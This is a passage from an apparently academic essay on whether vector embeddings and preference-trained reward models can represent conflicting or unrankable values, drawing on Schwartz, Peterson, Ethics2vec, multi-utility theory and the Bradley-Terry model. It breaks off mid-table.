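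Distinguishing opposites from synonyms still would not reveal which values conflict. The opposite of honesty is dishonesty, which is not a value. In *Beyond Cosine Similarity*, Tosun and Ezerceli (2026) trained a classifier on 843,000 pairs of Turkish concepts to distinguish synonyms, antonyms and members of the same category, and it scored 90% on a standard measure of accuracy. A perfect version would probably label honesty and kindness as members of the same category, since both are virtues, and that correct label would not show that the two can conflict.

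### Conflict as an angle

Unlike distance, the angle between two vectors has a maximum. If every vector has length 1, a cosine of −1 can represent complete conflict, 0 no relation and 1 complete agreement. Privacy and free speech can each conflict with national security. If both conflict with it completely, their vectors must both point in the opposite direction from its vector, which makes them identical, as the vectors for kindness and loyalty were under RotatE's half turn. Yet privacy and free speech conflict with each other whenever a newspaper wants to publish someone's medical records.

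Allowing for error does not help much. If the vectors for privacy and free speech are each within 30° of pointing exactly away from security, they are at most 60° apart, because angles also obey the triangle inequality. Their cosine is then at least 0.5, which would suggest that the two values support each other. Schubert notes in *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity* that cosine similarity does not obey the inequality. For three vectors at 0°, 45° and 90°, one minus the cosine is 0.29 for each neighbouring pair but 1 for the outer pair. However, switching from angles to cosines does not move the vectors, so privacy and free speech stay just as close.

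A further limit applies when many values conflict with one another. Take $n$ vectors of length 1 and add them up. The squared length of the sum cannot be negative, so

$$0 \le \|v_1 + \dots + v_n\|^2 = n + \sum_{i \ne j} v_i \cdot v_j.$$

Each $v_i \cdot v_j$ is a cosine, and the last sum contains $n(n-1)$ of them. Their average is therefore at least

$$-\frac{n}{n(n-1)} = -\frac{1}{n-1}.$$

Cosine similarity cannot represent ten values that all conflict strongly with one another. The lowest cosine that every pair can share is −0.5 (an angle of 120°) for three values, but about −0.11 (96°) for ten, which is close to the 90° that stands for no relation. Adding dimensions does not lower these limits. The cosines of the 45 pairs formed by ten values must add up to at least −5, so five pairs could be exact opposites with all the others at right angles, or every pair could have a cosine of about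 −0.11.

The number of dimensions sets a separate limit, because at most $d + 1$ vectors in $d$ dimensions can all have negative cosines with one another. *Bounds on Non Positive Inner Product Sets in Real Vector Space* gives a short proof. Suppose there are $n$ such vectors, and set one aside as $z$. If the others are not independent, some weighted sum of them equals zero, with weights that are not all zero. Moving the terms with negative weights to the other side leaves two sums with positive weights, both equal to some vector $w$. No vector appears on both sides, so the dot product of the two sides, $w \cdot w$, is a sum of negative terms, or zero if one side is empty. A squared length cannot be negative, so $w = 0$. But at least one side contains vectors, and they all have negative dot products with $z$, so $w \cdot z$ must be negative, which contradicts $w = 0$. The $n - 1$ vectors are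 therefore independent. Since $d$ dimensions allow at most $d$ independent vectors, $n$ is at most $d + 1$.

A flat chart can show at most three values whose vectors all point away from one another, with every pair more than 90° apart. In 768 dimensions the limit is 769, but the average cosine between pairs of that many vectors cannot be lower than −0.0013.

These limits do not contradict the earlier example of a thousand mutually conflicting values in three dimensions. That model learned a threshold for conflict that almost any angle met. A read-out that treats 90° as neutral has a fixed threshold, so it cannot count almost every angle as a conflict.

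### Schwartz's circle

Angles and distances should measure conflict best where values that oppose the same thing also support each other. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz argues in *Basic Human Values* that people's basic values have roughly this structure. He arranges ten of them around a circle: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism, with tradition and conformity sharing a segment. Power and achievement, which serve the self, lie opposite universalism and benevolence, which serve others. Self-direction and stimulation lie opposite security, conformity and tradition.

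The circle comes from questionnaires. People rate how important various values are to them, or how closely they resemble a person with certain goals, and researchers average the answers into ten scores per person. They then calculate the correlation between each pair of scores across people. Multidimensional scaling places the ten values as points on a plane, with higher correlations represented by shorter distances. The distances usually can't match every correlation, and researchers call the misfit "stress".

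Values on opposite sides of this circle need not be negatively correlated. In *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, Borg and Bardi (2016) surveyed 54,673 adults in 29 European countries and found that 98% of the correlations among the ten values were positive, with an average of 0.27 and a minimum of −0.04. The circle still appeared because scaling places values by the relative size of their correlations. A correlation is the cosine of the angle between two columns of scores after each column's average is subtracted, so by that angle almost no pair of values in the survey was opposed.

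Researchers often subtract each person's average rating first, which leaves only the relative importance of the values. This reduced the stress (misfit) of a perfectly circular arrangement from 0.101 to 0.045. But it also makes each person's ten adjusted scores add to zero. If the scores all vary by the same amount, their correlations must average −1/9, the lowest average possible for ten vectors, so even random ratings would show some opposition. The subtraction also removes information about how much people care about values overall. Someone who rates everything as unimportant can have the same relative priorities as someone who rates everything highly, but is probably less troubled when values clash.

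Schwartz reports evidence for the circle from 67 nations, but a stricter test gave it weaker support. In *Testing the Circular Structure of Human Values*, Steinmetz, Isidor and Baeuerle (2012) combined 318 sets of correlations from about 251,000 people and sorted them into eight clusters. Only three clusters fitted a circular model well and matched the theory adequately. They also cite evidence that multidimensional scaling is biased towards producing circles. The two broad oppositions seem better supported than the exact order of the ten values. Borg and Bardi, who also mapped people and values together in one space, found both oppositions in every sample they mapped.

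When two values are opposite each other on the circle, pursuing one tends to get in the way of pursuing the other. For example, seeking success for oneself is likely to obstruct helping others. This is a claim about motives in general, not about particular choices. Schwartz (2022), in *Understanding values*, notes that people do pursue competing values, "but not in a single act", and instead pursue them at different times and in different settings. Sartre's student could not do that. His devotion to his mother belongs under benevolence, which covers the welfare of people close to us, and the larger cause perhaps belongs under universalism. Those two values are neighbours on the circle, so his options would appear compatible. Maya's two promises to drive a friend to hospital would both fall under benevolence, at the same point on the circle.

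### Peterson's regions

The philosopher Martin Peterson represents cases, rather than values, as points in a space. Peterson (2017) draws on Peter Gärdenfors's theory of conceptual spaces, in which a concept is a region of a space where similar things lie close together. His book *The Ethics of Technology* applies the method to five principles, concerning costs and benefits, precaution, sustainability, autonomy and fairness. Each principle has a paradigm case, a clear example of a situation in which it applies. As Lokhorst (2018) explains in a review of the book, every other point belongs with the nearest paradigm case, which divides the space into Voronoi regions. A new case therefore falls under the principle whose paradigm case it most resembles.

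Regions can overlap when a principle has several paradigm cases. Suppose cases lie along a line, with paradigms for precaution at 0 and 2 and paradigms for costs and benefits at 8 and 10. The boundary is halfway between the two paradigms we compare, so it is at 4 if we use those at 0 and 8, and at 6 if we use those at 2 and 10. Cases between 4 and 6 are in a grey area, where which principle applies depends on the choice of paradigms. Peterson thinks that acts in grey areas can be right to some degree and wrong to some degree, and he later defended a gradualist theory in *Ethics in the Gray Area* (2023).

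Measuring the distance from a case to each paradigm is better than measuring the distance between two values. Each case has its own position, so two principles can compete over one case and not over the next. A system could also keep the case's distances to both paradigms after reaching a verdict, which would preserve some information about the principle it decided against.

Shrader-Frechette, in another review of the book, asks whether geometry would help ethics as much as decision theory and cost-benefit analysis have. One reason to doubt that it would is that the method depends on judgements of similarity, which Tversky found can change with the order of comparison. The bookseller Akademika mentions three large studies in which more than 1,000 people applied the method. Such studies can show how people compare cases, but even complete agreement would not show which similarities ought to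 matter.

The triangle inequality is a problem here as well. If two paradigms are 10 apart, no case can be within 4 of both. Yet a serious dilemma may be a clear example of two principles, just as Cuba was similar to both Jamaica and Russia, which were unlike each other. If the paradigms for devotion and resistance are far apart, Sartre's student has to be far from at least one of them. If his case were placed halfway between them, it would look like a poor example of both. A defender could measure similarity to each paradigm in a different respect, which would allow the student to be close to both. But this would require two separate measures of distance, so the cases would no longer share a single geometry.

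### A common space for incommensurable criteria

*Ethics2vec* (Bontempi, 2025) addresses values that lack a common measure. Bontempi argues that artificial and human values can be aligned only in a common space with a metric, and proposes to find such a space by working backwards from what a machine does.

Suppose a self-driving car has to decide whether an object ahead is a pedestrian. It brakes when an internal score passes some threshold. Out of 10,000 objects, 100 are pedestrians and 9,900 are harmless. Lowering the threshold slightly would make the car brake for two more pedestrians, but also for 99 more harmless objects. If the designers chose the threshold to minimise total loss, those changes must balance, so they treated one missed pedestrian as equal to 49.5 needless stops. In general,

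$$\frac{L_{FP}}{L_{FN}} = \frac{d\,\mathrm{TPR}}{d\,\mathrm{FPR}} \cdot \frac{P_P}{P_N},$$

where $L_{FP}$ is the loss from a needless stop and $L_{FN}$ the loss from a missed pedestrian. TPR and FPR are the proportions of pedestrians and of harmless objects for which the car brakes, and $P_P$ and $P_N$ are how common each kind of object is. The car's "ethics vector" consists of the rates at which TPR and FPR change as the threshold moves.

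In a simulation, Bontempi recovered the loss ratios of 20 artificial agents in this way. An extension of the method to continuous decisions compared ten driving styles on a simulated 250-kilometre journey by how each traded the risk of an accident against the risk of being late.

The method could help audit a machine whose designers have not disclosed their priorities. But the distance between two of these vectors means little. If engineers multiplied a car's internal scores and its threshold by ten, it would brake in the same situations, but both numbers in its vector would be ten times smaller, so the two versions would be far apart in the space. The ratio of losses depends only on the vector's direction and how common pedestrians are.

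The method also does not show that the values have a common measure. It assumes that the machine minimises a weighted sum, and that anyone who accepts the machine's behaviour has weights for which that behaviour is best. Every threshold then implies an exchange rate, even a threshold picked at random. In Bontempi's example, an Italian driver accepts, in the crowded streets of Naples, a car trained in the deserts of Arizona, and so implicitly gives human life a lower weight than the designers intended. But the driver may not know how often the car fails to brake.

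She might also have no exact exchange rate. Suppose she thinks that a missed pedestrian is worse than 20 needless stops and less bad than a million, but that nothing determines which is worse for numbers in between. Ethics2vec would still infer a rate of 49.5, because that is the rate of the car she accepted.

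## Can vectors represent options that cannot be ranked?

Vectors can represent unrankable options if the read-out compares them without first reducing each to a single score. Suppose Sartre's student could send his mother money from England, so joining also serves devotion a little. With devotion as the first coordinate and resistance as the second, staying is A = (9, 2) and joining is B = (3, 8). A slightly better version of staying, in which he finds work nearer home, is A+ = (9.5, 2). An equal-weight sum gives A and B 11 points each and A+ 11.5. This read-out fails the small-improvement test because the slight improvement is enough to rank staying above joining.

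The coordinate-by-coordinate rule passes this test. Under that rule, one option dominates another if it is at least as high on every coordinate and higher on at least one. A+ dominates A, but neither A+ nor A dominates B, and B dominates neither of them.

### Several scales instead of one

Dominance is the simplest case of a multi-utility representation. Write $x \succeq y$ for "x is at least as good as y". A set $U$ of numerical scales represents the ranking if

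$$x \succeq y \quad \text{if and only if} \quad u(x) \ge u(y) \text{ for every } u \text{ in } U.$$

Vectors can represent options that cannot be ranked if each number in an option's vector is its score on a different scale. One option is better than another if it scores at least as high on every scale and higher on at least one. Two options with identical scores are equally good, and two options are unranked if each scores higher than the other on some scale. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (2021) credits this idea to Ok's *Utility representation of an incomplete preference relation* (2002).

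Vectors can represent any finite ranking, even an incomplete one, provided that it is transitive and counts each option as at least as good as itself. Each option $z$ gets its own scale, on which an option scores 1 if it is at least as good as $z$ and 0 if not. Then $x$ is at least as good as $y$ exactly when $x$ scores at least as high as $y$ on every scale. If $x$ is at least as good as $y$, then by transitivity $x$ scores 1 wherever $y$ does, so it never scores lower. If $x$ is not at least as good as $y$, it scores 0 on $y$'s scale, where $y$ scores 1. With scales for A, B and A+ in that order, A becomes (1, 0, 0), B becomes (0, 1, 0) and A+ becomes (1, 0, 1), so A+ ranks above A, and B is unranked against both.

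The student's options have uncertain outcomes. If he joins, he may fight or fill in forms. Economists treat such options as lotteries. The classical theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern ranks lotteries by the expected value of a single utility, and assumes that people can rank every pair. Aumann found this assumption "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint", and his *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962) develops a parallel theory without it.

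Aumann's utility is still a single number. It is always higher for a better lottery, but it can also be higher for one of two lotteries when neither is better. Likewise, the equal-weight sum correctly puts A+ above A, which A+ dominates, but it also puts A+ above B, although neither dominates the other. Such a number is still useful because no other option beats an option that maximises it, as Bosi and Zuanon explain in *Continuity and continuous multi-utility representations of nontotal preorders*. In a correction, Aumann (1964) withdrew one of the original theorems as stated, but it holds if a finite number of linear functions define the ranking, or under a stronger continuity assumption.

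*Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, 2001; journal version 2004) proves that a set of utility functions can represent an incomplete ranking of lotteries. Lottery $p$ is at least as good as lottery $q$ if and only if its expected utility is at least as high under every function in the set. The theorem requires that the possible prizes form a compact metric space, as any finite list does, and that the ranking is transitive, continuous and independent. Independence means that mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change how they compare. For example, if joining and staying are unranked, a coin toss between joining and falling ill is also unranked against a coin toss between staying and falling ill.

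The gaps in such a ranking can have different sources. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* distinguishes incomplete beliefs from incomplete tastes. The student might lack a definite probability of reaching the fighting, a definite view of how much the fighting matters, or both.

These theorems allow infinitely many scales, but an embedding has a fixed number of coordinates. Evren and Ok (2011), in *On the multi-utility representation of preference relations*, found that the conditions for a representation are surprisingly weak unless the set of scales has to be finite.

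### How many coordinates an order needs

Ben Dushnik and Edwin Miller defined the dimension of a partial order in 1941 as the smallest number of complete rankings that agree on exactly the comparisons in the order. *On multipartite posets* (2007) equivalently defines it as the fewest coordinates needed to reproduce the order by dominance.

The standard example of an order with high dimension has $2n$ items. Suppose that for each of $n$ basic needs, there is a small charity that meets only that need and a large charity that meets all the others. A large charity is better than a small one if it meets the small one's need, and otherwise the two are unranked. With food, shelter and medicine as the needs, the large charity that omits food is better than the small shelter charity, but unranked against the small food charity. Small charities are unranked against one another, and so are large ones.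 One coordinate per need is enough to represent this order. The small food charity is (1, 0, 0) and the large one that omits food is (0, 1, 1).

Fewer coordinates will not do. Let $a_i$ be the small charity for need $i$ and $b_i$ the large one that omits it. They are unranked, so some scale must put $a_i$ above $b_i$. Suppose a single scale did this for two needs, $i$ and $j$. On that scale,

$$a_i > b_i \ge a_j > b_j \ge a_i,$$

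which is circular. Each need therefore requires a scale of its own. Candeal (2024), in *Finite multi-utility representable preferences and Pareto orderings*, extends the pattern to an infinite list, which no finite number of scales can represent.

Hiraguchi proved in the 1950s that a partial order on $N \geq 4$ items needs at most $N/2$ coordinates. A vector of 768 numbers can therefore represent any partial order on 1,537 options, but it cannot represent the order on the 1,538 charities that correspond to 769 needs.

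A read-out that compares a dot product with a learned threshold can need far fewer dimensions than dominance. Each small charity is worse than every large one except its own counterpart, which is the same pattern as the thousand mutually conflicting values that fitted into three dimensions with it. Unlike dominance, this read-out does not guarantee that the comparisons are transitive.

Finding the smallest sufficient number of coordinates is usually impractical. *On hybrid order dimension* (2020) notes that efficient algorithms can test whether two are enough, but that Mihalis Yannakakis proved the same question NP-complete for three or more. No fast general method is known for NP-complete problems, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. *The Complexity of the Partial Order Dimension Problem* (2015) proves that the problem stays hard even if each item is comparable to at most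 five others. According to *The Hardness of Approximating the Threshold Dimension, Boxicity and Cubicity* (2009), no fast algorithm can even guarantee an approximation within a factor of roughly $\sqrt{N}$, under a standard assumption. This matters only to a designer with fewer than $N/2$ coordinates, who may be unable to find out whether a model that fails to fit the order has too few coordinates or was trained badly.

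The philosopher Joshua Gert proposed giving each option a range of scores on one scale, and counting one option as better than another if the bottom of its range is above the top of the other's. Rabinowicz (2008) shows in *Value Relations* that this fails for a trip to Australia and a trip to South Africa, each of which can come with a $100 bonus. The bonus improves either trip, but neither trip with the bonus is better than the other without it. On Gert's rule, each trip's range with the bonus must be wholly above its range without it. Whichever trip has the higher top without the bonus will then, with the bonus, have a range wholly above the other trip's range without it. The rule therefore ranks the first above the second, though it should leave them unranked.

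A weaker rule counts an option as better if both ends of its range are higher. The two ends then work as two coordinates, so the rule can represent any order of dimension two. It cannot represent the order of the six charities for food, shelter and medicine, which needs more than two coordinates.

### Easy conflicts that dominance leaves unranked

Dominance passes the small-improvement test too easily, because it can leave options unranked even after a large improvement. An option of (100, 7.9) would be unranked against B = (3, 8), since no gain in devotion can make up for losing a tenth of a point of resistance. Dominance would not even rank the options in Plato's case of the borrowed weapon, since returning the weapon does better on one value.

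Adding coordinates makes dominance rarer. If two options have independent random scores on $d$ coordinates, with no ties, the chance that one dominates the other is $2^{1-d}$, which is one in two for two coordinates and one in 512 for ten. A read-out that applied dominance to 768 such coordinates would almost never rank one option above the other.

### A range of permissible weights

Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021) suggest in *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion* that options typically become unrankable when each does better on different criteria and there is no fixed exchange rate between the criteria. There may still be a range of admissible weights for the criteria. One option is then better than another if it comes out ahead under every admissible weighting, and the ranking is left open if the order depends on which weighting is used.

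Let the weight on devotion be any number $w$ from 0.4 to 0.6, with $1 - w$ on resistance. An option's total is linear in $w$, so checking $w = 0.4$ and $w = 0.6$ is enough.

| Option | Total at $w = 0.4$ | Total at $w = 0.6$ | Compared with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| B = (3, 8) | 6.0 | 5.0 | |
| A = (9, 2) | 4.8 | 6.2 | Unranked |
| A+ = (9.5, 2) | 5.0 | 6.5 | Unranked |
| (13, 2) | 6.4 | 8.6 | Better |

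A small gain in devotion does not settle the choice, but a large one does. Under these weights, a gain of more than one and a half points on either value makes up for a loss of one point on the other. Narrowing the range to a single weight restores the weighted sum and its complete ranking. Widening it to 0 through 1 restores dominance, apart from some ties at the edges. The two columns of totals form new vectors for the options, which the read-out compares coordinate by coordinate.

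The same method suits the driver who had no exact exchange rate between missed pedestrians and needless stops. Ethics2vec inferred a single rate for her, but a range of permissible rates would fit her views better.

Hájek and Rabinowicz add degrees to this picture, calling an option "almost better" than another if it ranks above it under nearly all permissible rankings. If every weight in the range counts equally, A ranks above B under 50% of the weights, A+ ranks above B under 60%, and (11.5, 2) ranks above B under about 93%. A system could report these percentages instead of just "unranked", which would show that a small improvement had made some difference.

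However, it should not treat "almost better" as "better". Hájek and Rabinowicz describe four options with three permissible rankings, from best to worst: 3-2-1-4, 2-1-4-3 and 1-4-3-2. Two of the three rankings put option 2 above option 1, two put 3 above 2, and two put 4 above 3, yet all three put 1 above 4. If two-thirds were enough for "better", each option would be better than the one before, but option 4 would be worse than option 1. With longer lists of options, the same contradiction arises for any threshold short of unanimity.

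### Who sets the range?

Hájek and Rabinowicz count a ranking as permissible unless people ought not to have it. Which weights to include in the range is therefore a moral question, and a survey of opinion cannot settle it alone. Some people who give devotion no weight may be wrong, and a range that included their weights would leave too many options unranked.

Firm judgements about particular cases can narrow the range of permissible weights. If (13, 2) is better than B, every permissible weight on devotion must be above 0.375. If A+ is not better than B, at least one must be 0.48 or lower. The bottom of the range then lies between those two figures, and further judgements would locate it more closely. But people have firm judgements mainly about easy cases, so evidence is scarce near the boundary, where a system needs it most. Another problem is that the usual methods of training on human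 raters' judgements assume that a single score explains them.

The range also has implausibly sharp edges. With weights from 0.4 to 0.6, an option of (12.1, 2) is better than B but one of (11.9, 2) is not, which is the same problem as the exact dollar amount. Hájek and Rabinowicz reply that the set of permissible rankings can itself be vague. If the bottom of the range could equally well be anywhere from 0.38 to 0.42, an option with 2 points for resistance would be clearly better than B if it had more than about 12.8 points for devotion, and a borderline case between about 11.3 and 12.8. This replaces one sharp edge with two less important ones, at the limits of the borderline zone. Blurring those too would only move the problem again, though a system that reports percentages depends less on where any single edge falls.

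Philosophers who think that hard cases are only vague can use the same vectors and weights, treating each weight as one way of making "better" precise. Hájek and Rabinowicz accept that this gives a parallel model. When different weights rank two options differently, the vagueness model implies that it is indeterminate which of the three ordinary relations (better, worse or equally good) holds, whereas the original model implies that none of them does.

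### Parity and incomparability

Rabinowicz uses permissible rankings to distinguish parity, Chang's fourth relation, from incomparability. A person can prefer the first of two options, prefer the second, be indifferent, or have no settled attitude. Two options are on a par if it is permissible to prefer the first and also permissible to prefer the second. They are incomparable if the only permissible response is to have no settled attitude. Any non-empty combination of the four responses could be permissible, which makes 15 relations conceptually possible, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

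The model with weights from 0.4 to 0.6 cannot represent incomparability. Each weight gives every option a number, so each permissible ranking is complete, and every unranked pair counts as on a par. To represent incomparable options, a designer would have to include incomplete permissible rankings. Hájek and Rabinowicz set this possibility aside.

A full list of which options are better, worse and equally good does not contain this extra information. As Rabinowicz points out, such a list shows which preferences are required, but not which others are permissible. Two systems could rank all the same pairs in the same way and still differ on whether staying and joining are on a par or incomparable. A multi-utility representation faithfully represents only the ranking, so it does not distinguish parity from incomparability.

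Rabinowicz is unsure whether options of the same general kind are ever incomparable, and suggests tragic dilemmas such as Sophie's as the most promising candidates. Perhaps Sophie should neither prefer to save one child nor be indifferent. The model also assumes that at least one ranking, possibly with gaps, is permissible. Rabinowicz acknowledges that this might not satisfy philosophers who believe that every option can be forbidden. Chang, who introduced the concept of parity, does not accept the model's clear definition of it because she rejects the underlying idea that facts about value reduce to facts about which preferences are permissible.

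### Schmeidler's theorem

Schmeidler (1971), in *A Condition for the Completeness of Partial Preference Relations*, proved that any incomplete ranking of a connected space must have some sudden change like the sharp boundary between "better" and "unranked" that these weights produce. A space is connected if it does not split into two separate pieces, each containing all its own limit points. Lines and planes are connected, while a pair of separate islands is not.

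The theorem concerns two kinds of continuity:

- Weak continuity: if a series of options, each at least as good as Y, gets closer and closer to some option, that option is also at least as good as Y. The same holds for "at most as good as".
- Strict continuity: if an option is better than Y, so are all options close enough to it. The same holds for "worse than".

If a transitive ranking of a connected space satisfies both conditions, and at least one option in it is better than another, the ranking is complete. This means that any two options can be compared, even though neither condition appears to require this.

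The proof has two steps. Suppose that X is better than Y, and take the set of all options that are better than Y or worse than X. By strict continuity, every member of this set has a small region around it that lies inside the set. The same set can be described as all the options that are at least as good as Y or at most as good as X, because anything exactly as good as Y is worse than X, and anything exactly as good as X is better than Y. By weak continuity, the set therefore contains all its limit points. In a connected space, only the empty set and the whole space have both properties, since any other such set would split the space in two. This set contains X, so it is the whole space, and every option is better than Y or worse than X.

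Suppose next that V and W are unranked. V is better than Y or worse than X. The two cases are symmetric, so suppose V is better than Y. By the first step applied to V and Y, every option is better than Y or worse than V. W is not worse than V, so W is also better than Y. Now consider the set of options worse than both V and W, which contains Y. This is the same as the set of options at most as good as both, because an option exactly as good as V and at most as good as W would make V at most as good as W, although they are unranked. By the same reasoning as before, this set is the whole space. But then it includes V, which cannot be worse than itself, so no two options are unranked.

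Dominance satisfies weak continuity but violates strict continuity. (4, 8) dominates B = (3, 8), but (4, 7.999) does not, and neither does any other option with even slightly less resistance than B. The permissible-weights model, which counts an option as better only if it scores higher under every permissible weight, satisfies strict continuity but violates weak continuity. (12.1, 2), (12.01, 2) and (12.001, 2) are all better than B, but they approach (12, 2), which ties with B at a weight of 0.4 and is neither better than B nor equally good.

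Economists have dropped each condition at different times. *The Continuity Postulate in Economic Theory* (2021) describes a 1969 paper in which Schmeidler modelled consumers with incomplete preferences and assumed only strict continuity. In *Continuity and Completeness under Risk*, Dubra (2010) considers rankings of lotteries over finitely many prizes that satisfy independence and contain at least one strict preference. He proves that any two of these properties imply the third: a form of weak continuity, a form of strict continuity, and completeness. The theorem of Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok assumes weak continuity. In *Connected Incomplete Preferences*, Gorno and Rivello (2020) treat the rankings in that theorem as both continuous and incomplete, because their definition of continuity covers only weak comparisons.

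The theorem does not apply to a finite set of embedded options. A, A+ and B are three separate points, so no series of other stored options approaches any of them, and both conditions hold trivially. The theorem does apply to a read-out that accepts every point in the plane. The read-out may use a continuous function, such as the smallest difference between two options on any coordinate, but the verdict it derives from that function still has to change abruptly somewhere. Bosi and Zuanon report a related result that if a finite number of continuous scores represent a ranking of a connected space, and each score rises with every strict improvement, the ranking is complete. This result does not apply to dominance, because the devotion score stays the same when only resistance improves.

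Changing how the embedding measures distance would not help. Giarlotta and Watson show in *A bi-preference interplay between transitivity and completeness* that the theorem does not depend on a geometry chosen in advance. If an incomplete ranking satisfies both conditions and contains a strict preference, the space must be disconnected.

How much this jump matters depends on why the options cannot be ranked. For Raz, a tiny change can turn a better option into one that cannot be compared with its rival. For Chang, the option only goes from better to on a par, so the two remain comparable. In practice, the jump matters when a new option is close to a boundary, where an error in the third decimal place could change the verdict.

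### Learned orders

Machine-learning researchers have built embeddings whose geometry is a partial order, mostly to represent which words or pictures are more general than others. Vendrov and colleagues introduced order embeddings in 2016. These use dominance directly, with a penalty that measures how far a pair is from satisfying it. Adapted to options, the penalty for "x is at least as good as y" is

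$$E(x, y) = \sum_i \max(0,\, y_i - x_i)^2.$$

Training reduces the penalty for true pairs and pushes it above a margin for false ones. The penalty for "A+ is at least as good as A" is 0. For A and B it is 36 in both directions, which marks them as unranked. Two equally good options would have a penalty of 0 in both directions. A model can learn this difference only from examples in which neither option is at least as good as the other. Pairs missing from the data can't serve as these examples, because their options could be ranked, equally good or unranked.

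Cone embeddings give each item a cone-shaped region and place everything below the item inside it. The cones nest, so the order is transitive. Ganea and colleagues (2018) put the cones in hyperbolic space, where volume grows exponentially with distance from the centre, so a branching tree fits into few dimensions. Rankings of options are seldom trees, however, because two careers that can't be ranked against each other are usually both better than some third career, and items on different branches of a tree have nothing below them in common. Reversing the order doesn't produce a tree either, because some other career is usually better than both.

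Box embeddings, which Vilnis and colleagues applied to knowledge graphs in 2018, represent each item as a box and order items by whether one box contains another. In $d$ dimensions, one box contains another if and only if each of its $d$ lower limits is at or below the other's and each of its $d$ upper limits is at or above the other's. Reversing the sign of the lower limits turns this into dominance on $2d$ coordinates, so boxes can represent the same orders as points that also use $2d$ numbers per item. Boxes can also partly overlap, which gives a graded measure, but the amount of overlap doesn't necessarily correspond to the share of permissible weights that favour an option.

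### What each coordinate takes for granted

All these read-outs assume that each coordinate ranks every option. If the first coordinate measures devotion, any two options must be comparable in devotion. But the student might show devotion by keeping his mother company or by earning enough for her medicine, and he may be as unable to rank those as he is to rank staying and joining. A designer could split devotion into company and support, but support may need splitting too.

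The mathematics guarantees that this process can end for any finite transitive ranking, but not that the resulting scales will represent values. For example, the scale on which an option scores 1 if it is at least as good as A doesn't measure anything the student cares about. Candeal's six-option example has vectors such as (3, 1, 1), which come from the options' positions in three complete rankings. These vectors preserve the order exactly, but their coordinates aren't identified with any values, so an embedding can represent which options are better without representing why.

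Using permissible weights requires stronger assumptions than using dominance, because the results depend on the size of the numbers. Multiplying every resistance score by ten leaves the dominance relations unchanged, but A becomes (9, 20) and B becomes (3, 80), and B is now better under every weight from 0.4 to 0.6. The weights make sense only relative to units for devotion and resistance, and some pluralists deny that such units exist. They can still agree that a large enough gain in devotion would make one option better overall, as (13, 2) is better than B. Rabinowicz accommodates them by using permissible rankings of whole options, which need no units. A designer who does the same has to decide directly how each permissible ranking orders the options, since the scores no longer determine the order.

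## Where does training turn a conflict into a tradeoff, and can it be avoided?

Vectors can leave two options unranked if the read-out compares them on more than one scale. The usual method of training AI systems on human judgements produces only one scale. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that this method assumes complete preferences. Someone who finds two options unrankable violates that assumption, but the trained system may show no sign of it.

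### One comparison, step by step

Suppose someone in the position of Sartre's student asks a chatbot what to do. One possible answer, A, recommends staying with his mother, and another, B, recommends joining the Free French. Developers typically use such a pair as follows:

1. A rater reads both answers and picks the better one.
2. A language model turns the question and each answer into a vector.
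3. A small network, the head, turns each vector into one number, the answer's reward.
4. Training adjusts the rewards to fit the raters' picks.
5. The developers train the chatbot to give answers with high rewards. Its resulting tendency to give some answers rather than others is its policy.

The first step, in which raters compare answers, does the most damage. A rater who thinks neither answer is better still has to pick one, and the record then looks the same as if they had preferred it. No later step can recover the difference from that comparison. Some developers let raters decline to choose, but *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the most common practice is to discard those comparisons as errors.

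In the second step, the embedding may lose the difference between the two answers, because text embeddings often place opposite opinions on the same subject close together. The third step turns the conflict into a tradeoff, because the head combines any separate amounts of devotion and resistance into one number.

The fourth step normally uses the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of a pick depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

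$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}.$$

The loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's pick. When someone picks the answer with the lower reward, the model treats the pick as random error. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a more general version that multiplies the rewards by a "rationality parameter". When the parameter is zero, the model predicts that people choose at random, and as it grows, the model predicts that they pick the best option more reliably. A thoughtful rater who picks A on Monday and B on Tuesday because both claims are strong can therefore look just like a careless rater.

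### How a small improvement settles the matter

Suppose raters pick A over B half the time. A third answer, A+, also recommends staying but adds that the student could look for work nearer home. Raters pick A+ over A 95% of the time.

The model has to give A and B the same reward to fit the even split, and it has to score A+ above A by log(95/5), or about 2.94, to fit the 95%. A+ is then also 2.94 above B, so the model predicts that raters will choose A+ over B 95% of the time. But raters who find staying and joining impossible to rank would still choose A+ close to 50% of the time, because a remark about jobs does not settle whether to leave one's mother in wartime.

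The prediction fails because the model uses one number for both the size of an improvement and how much raters agree about it. The 95% means that nearly everyone notices the improvement, even if it is small, but the model can only represent that agreement as a large gap in reward.

The fifth step can magnify the mistake. The effect is easy to calculate for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the chatbot on the comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO treats the reward of an answer as $\lambda \ln(\pi/\pi_0)$, where $\pi_0$ and $\pi$ are the probabilities that the chatbot gives that answer before and after this training. A smaller $\lambda$ lets training change the chatbot more. If A+ and B were equally likely at first, a reward gap of 2.94 makes A+ 19 times as likely as B when $\lambda$ is 1, and 361 times as likely when $\lambda$ is one half. The chatbot would then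 almost always recommend staying, even though the raters could not choose between staying and joining.

Collecting the missing comparison does not solve the problem. Suppose the developers ask raters about A+ and B as well, get an even split, and fit the model to all three comparisons in equal numbers. The best it can do is this:

| Comparison | Raters who pick the first | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
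| A+ or A | 95% | 79% |
| A+ or B | 50% | 66% |
| A or B | 50% | 34% |

The model now ranks B above A, although the raters were evenly split between them. More data of the same kind would not change these figures.

A chatbot could also give a fourth answer that sets out both claims and recommends neither option, and raters might prefer it. The model would then give that answer a higher reward, but the reward would not show why raters preferred it. Their reason might be that staying and joining are unrankable, or that the answer was more polite.

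### What an even split can mean

An even split between A and B has at least four possible explanations, and the Bradley-Terry model responds to all of them with equal rewards. Further questions can separate some of them:

| Why raters split evenly | The same rater, asked again | A+ against B |
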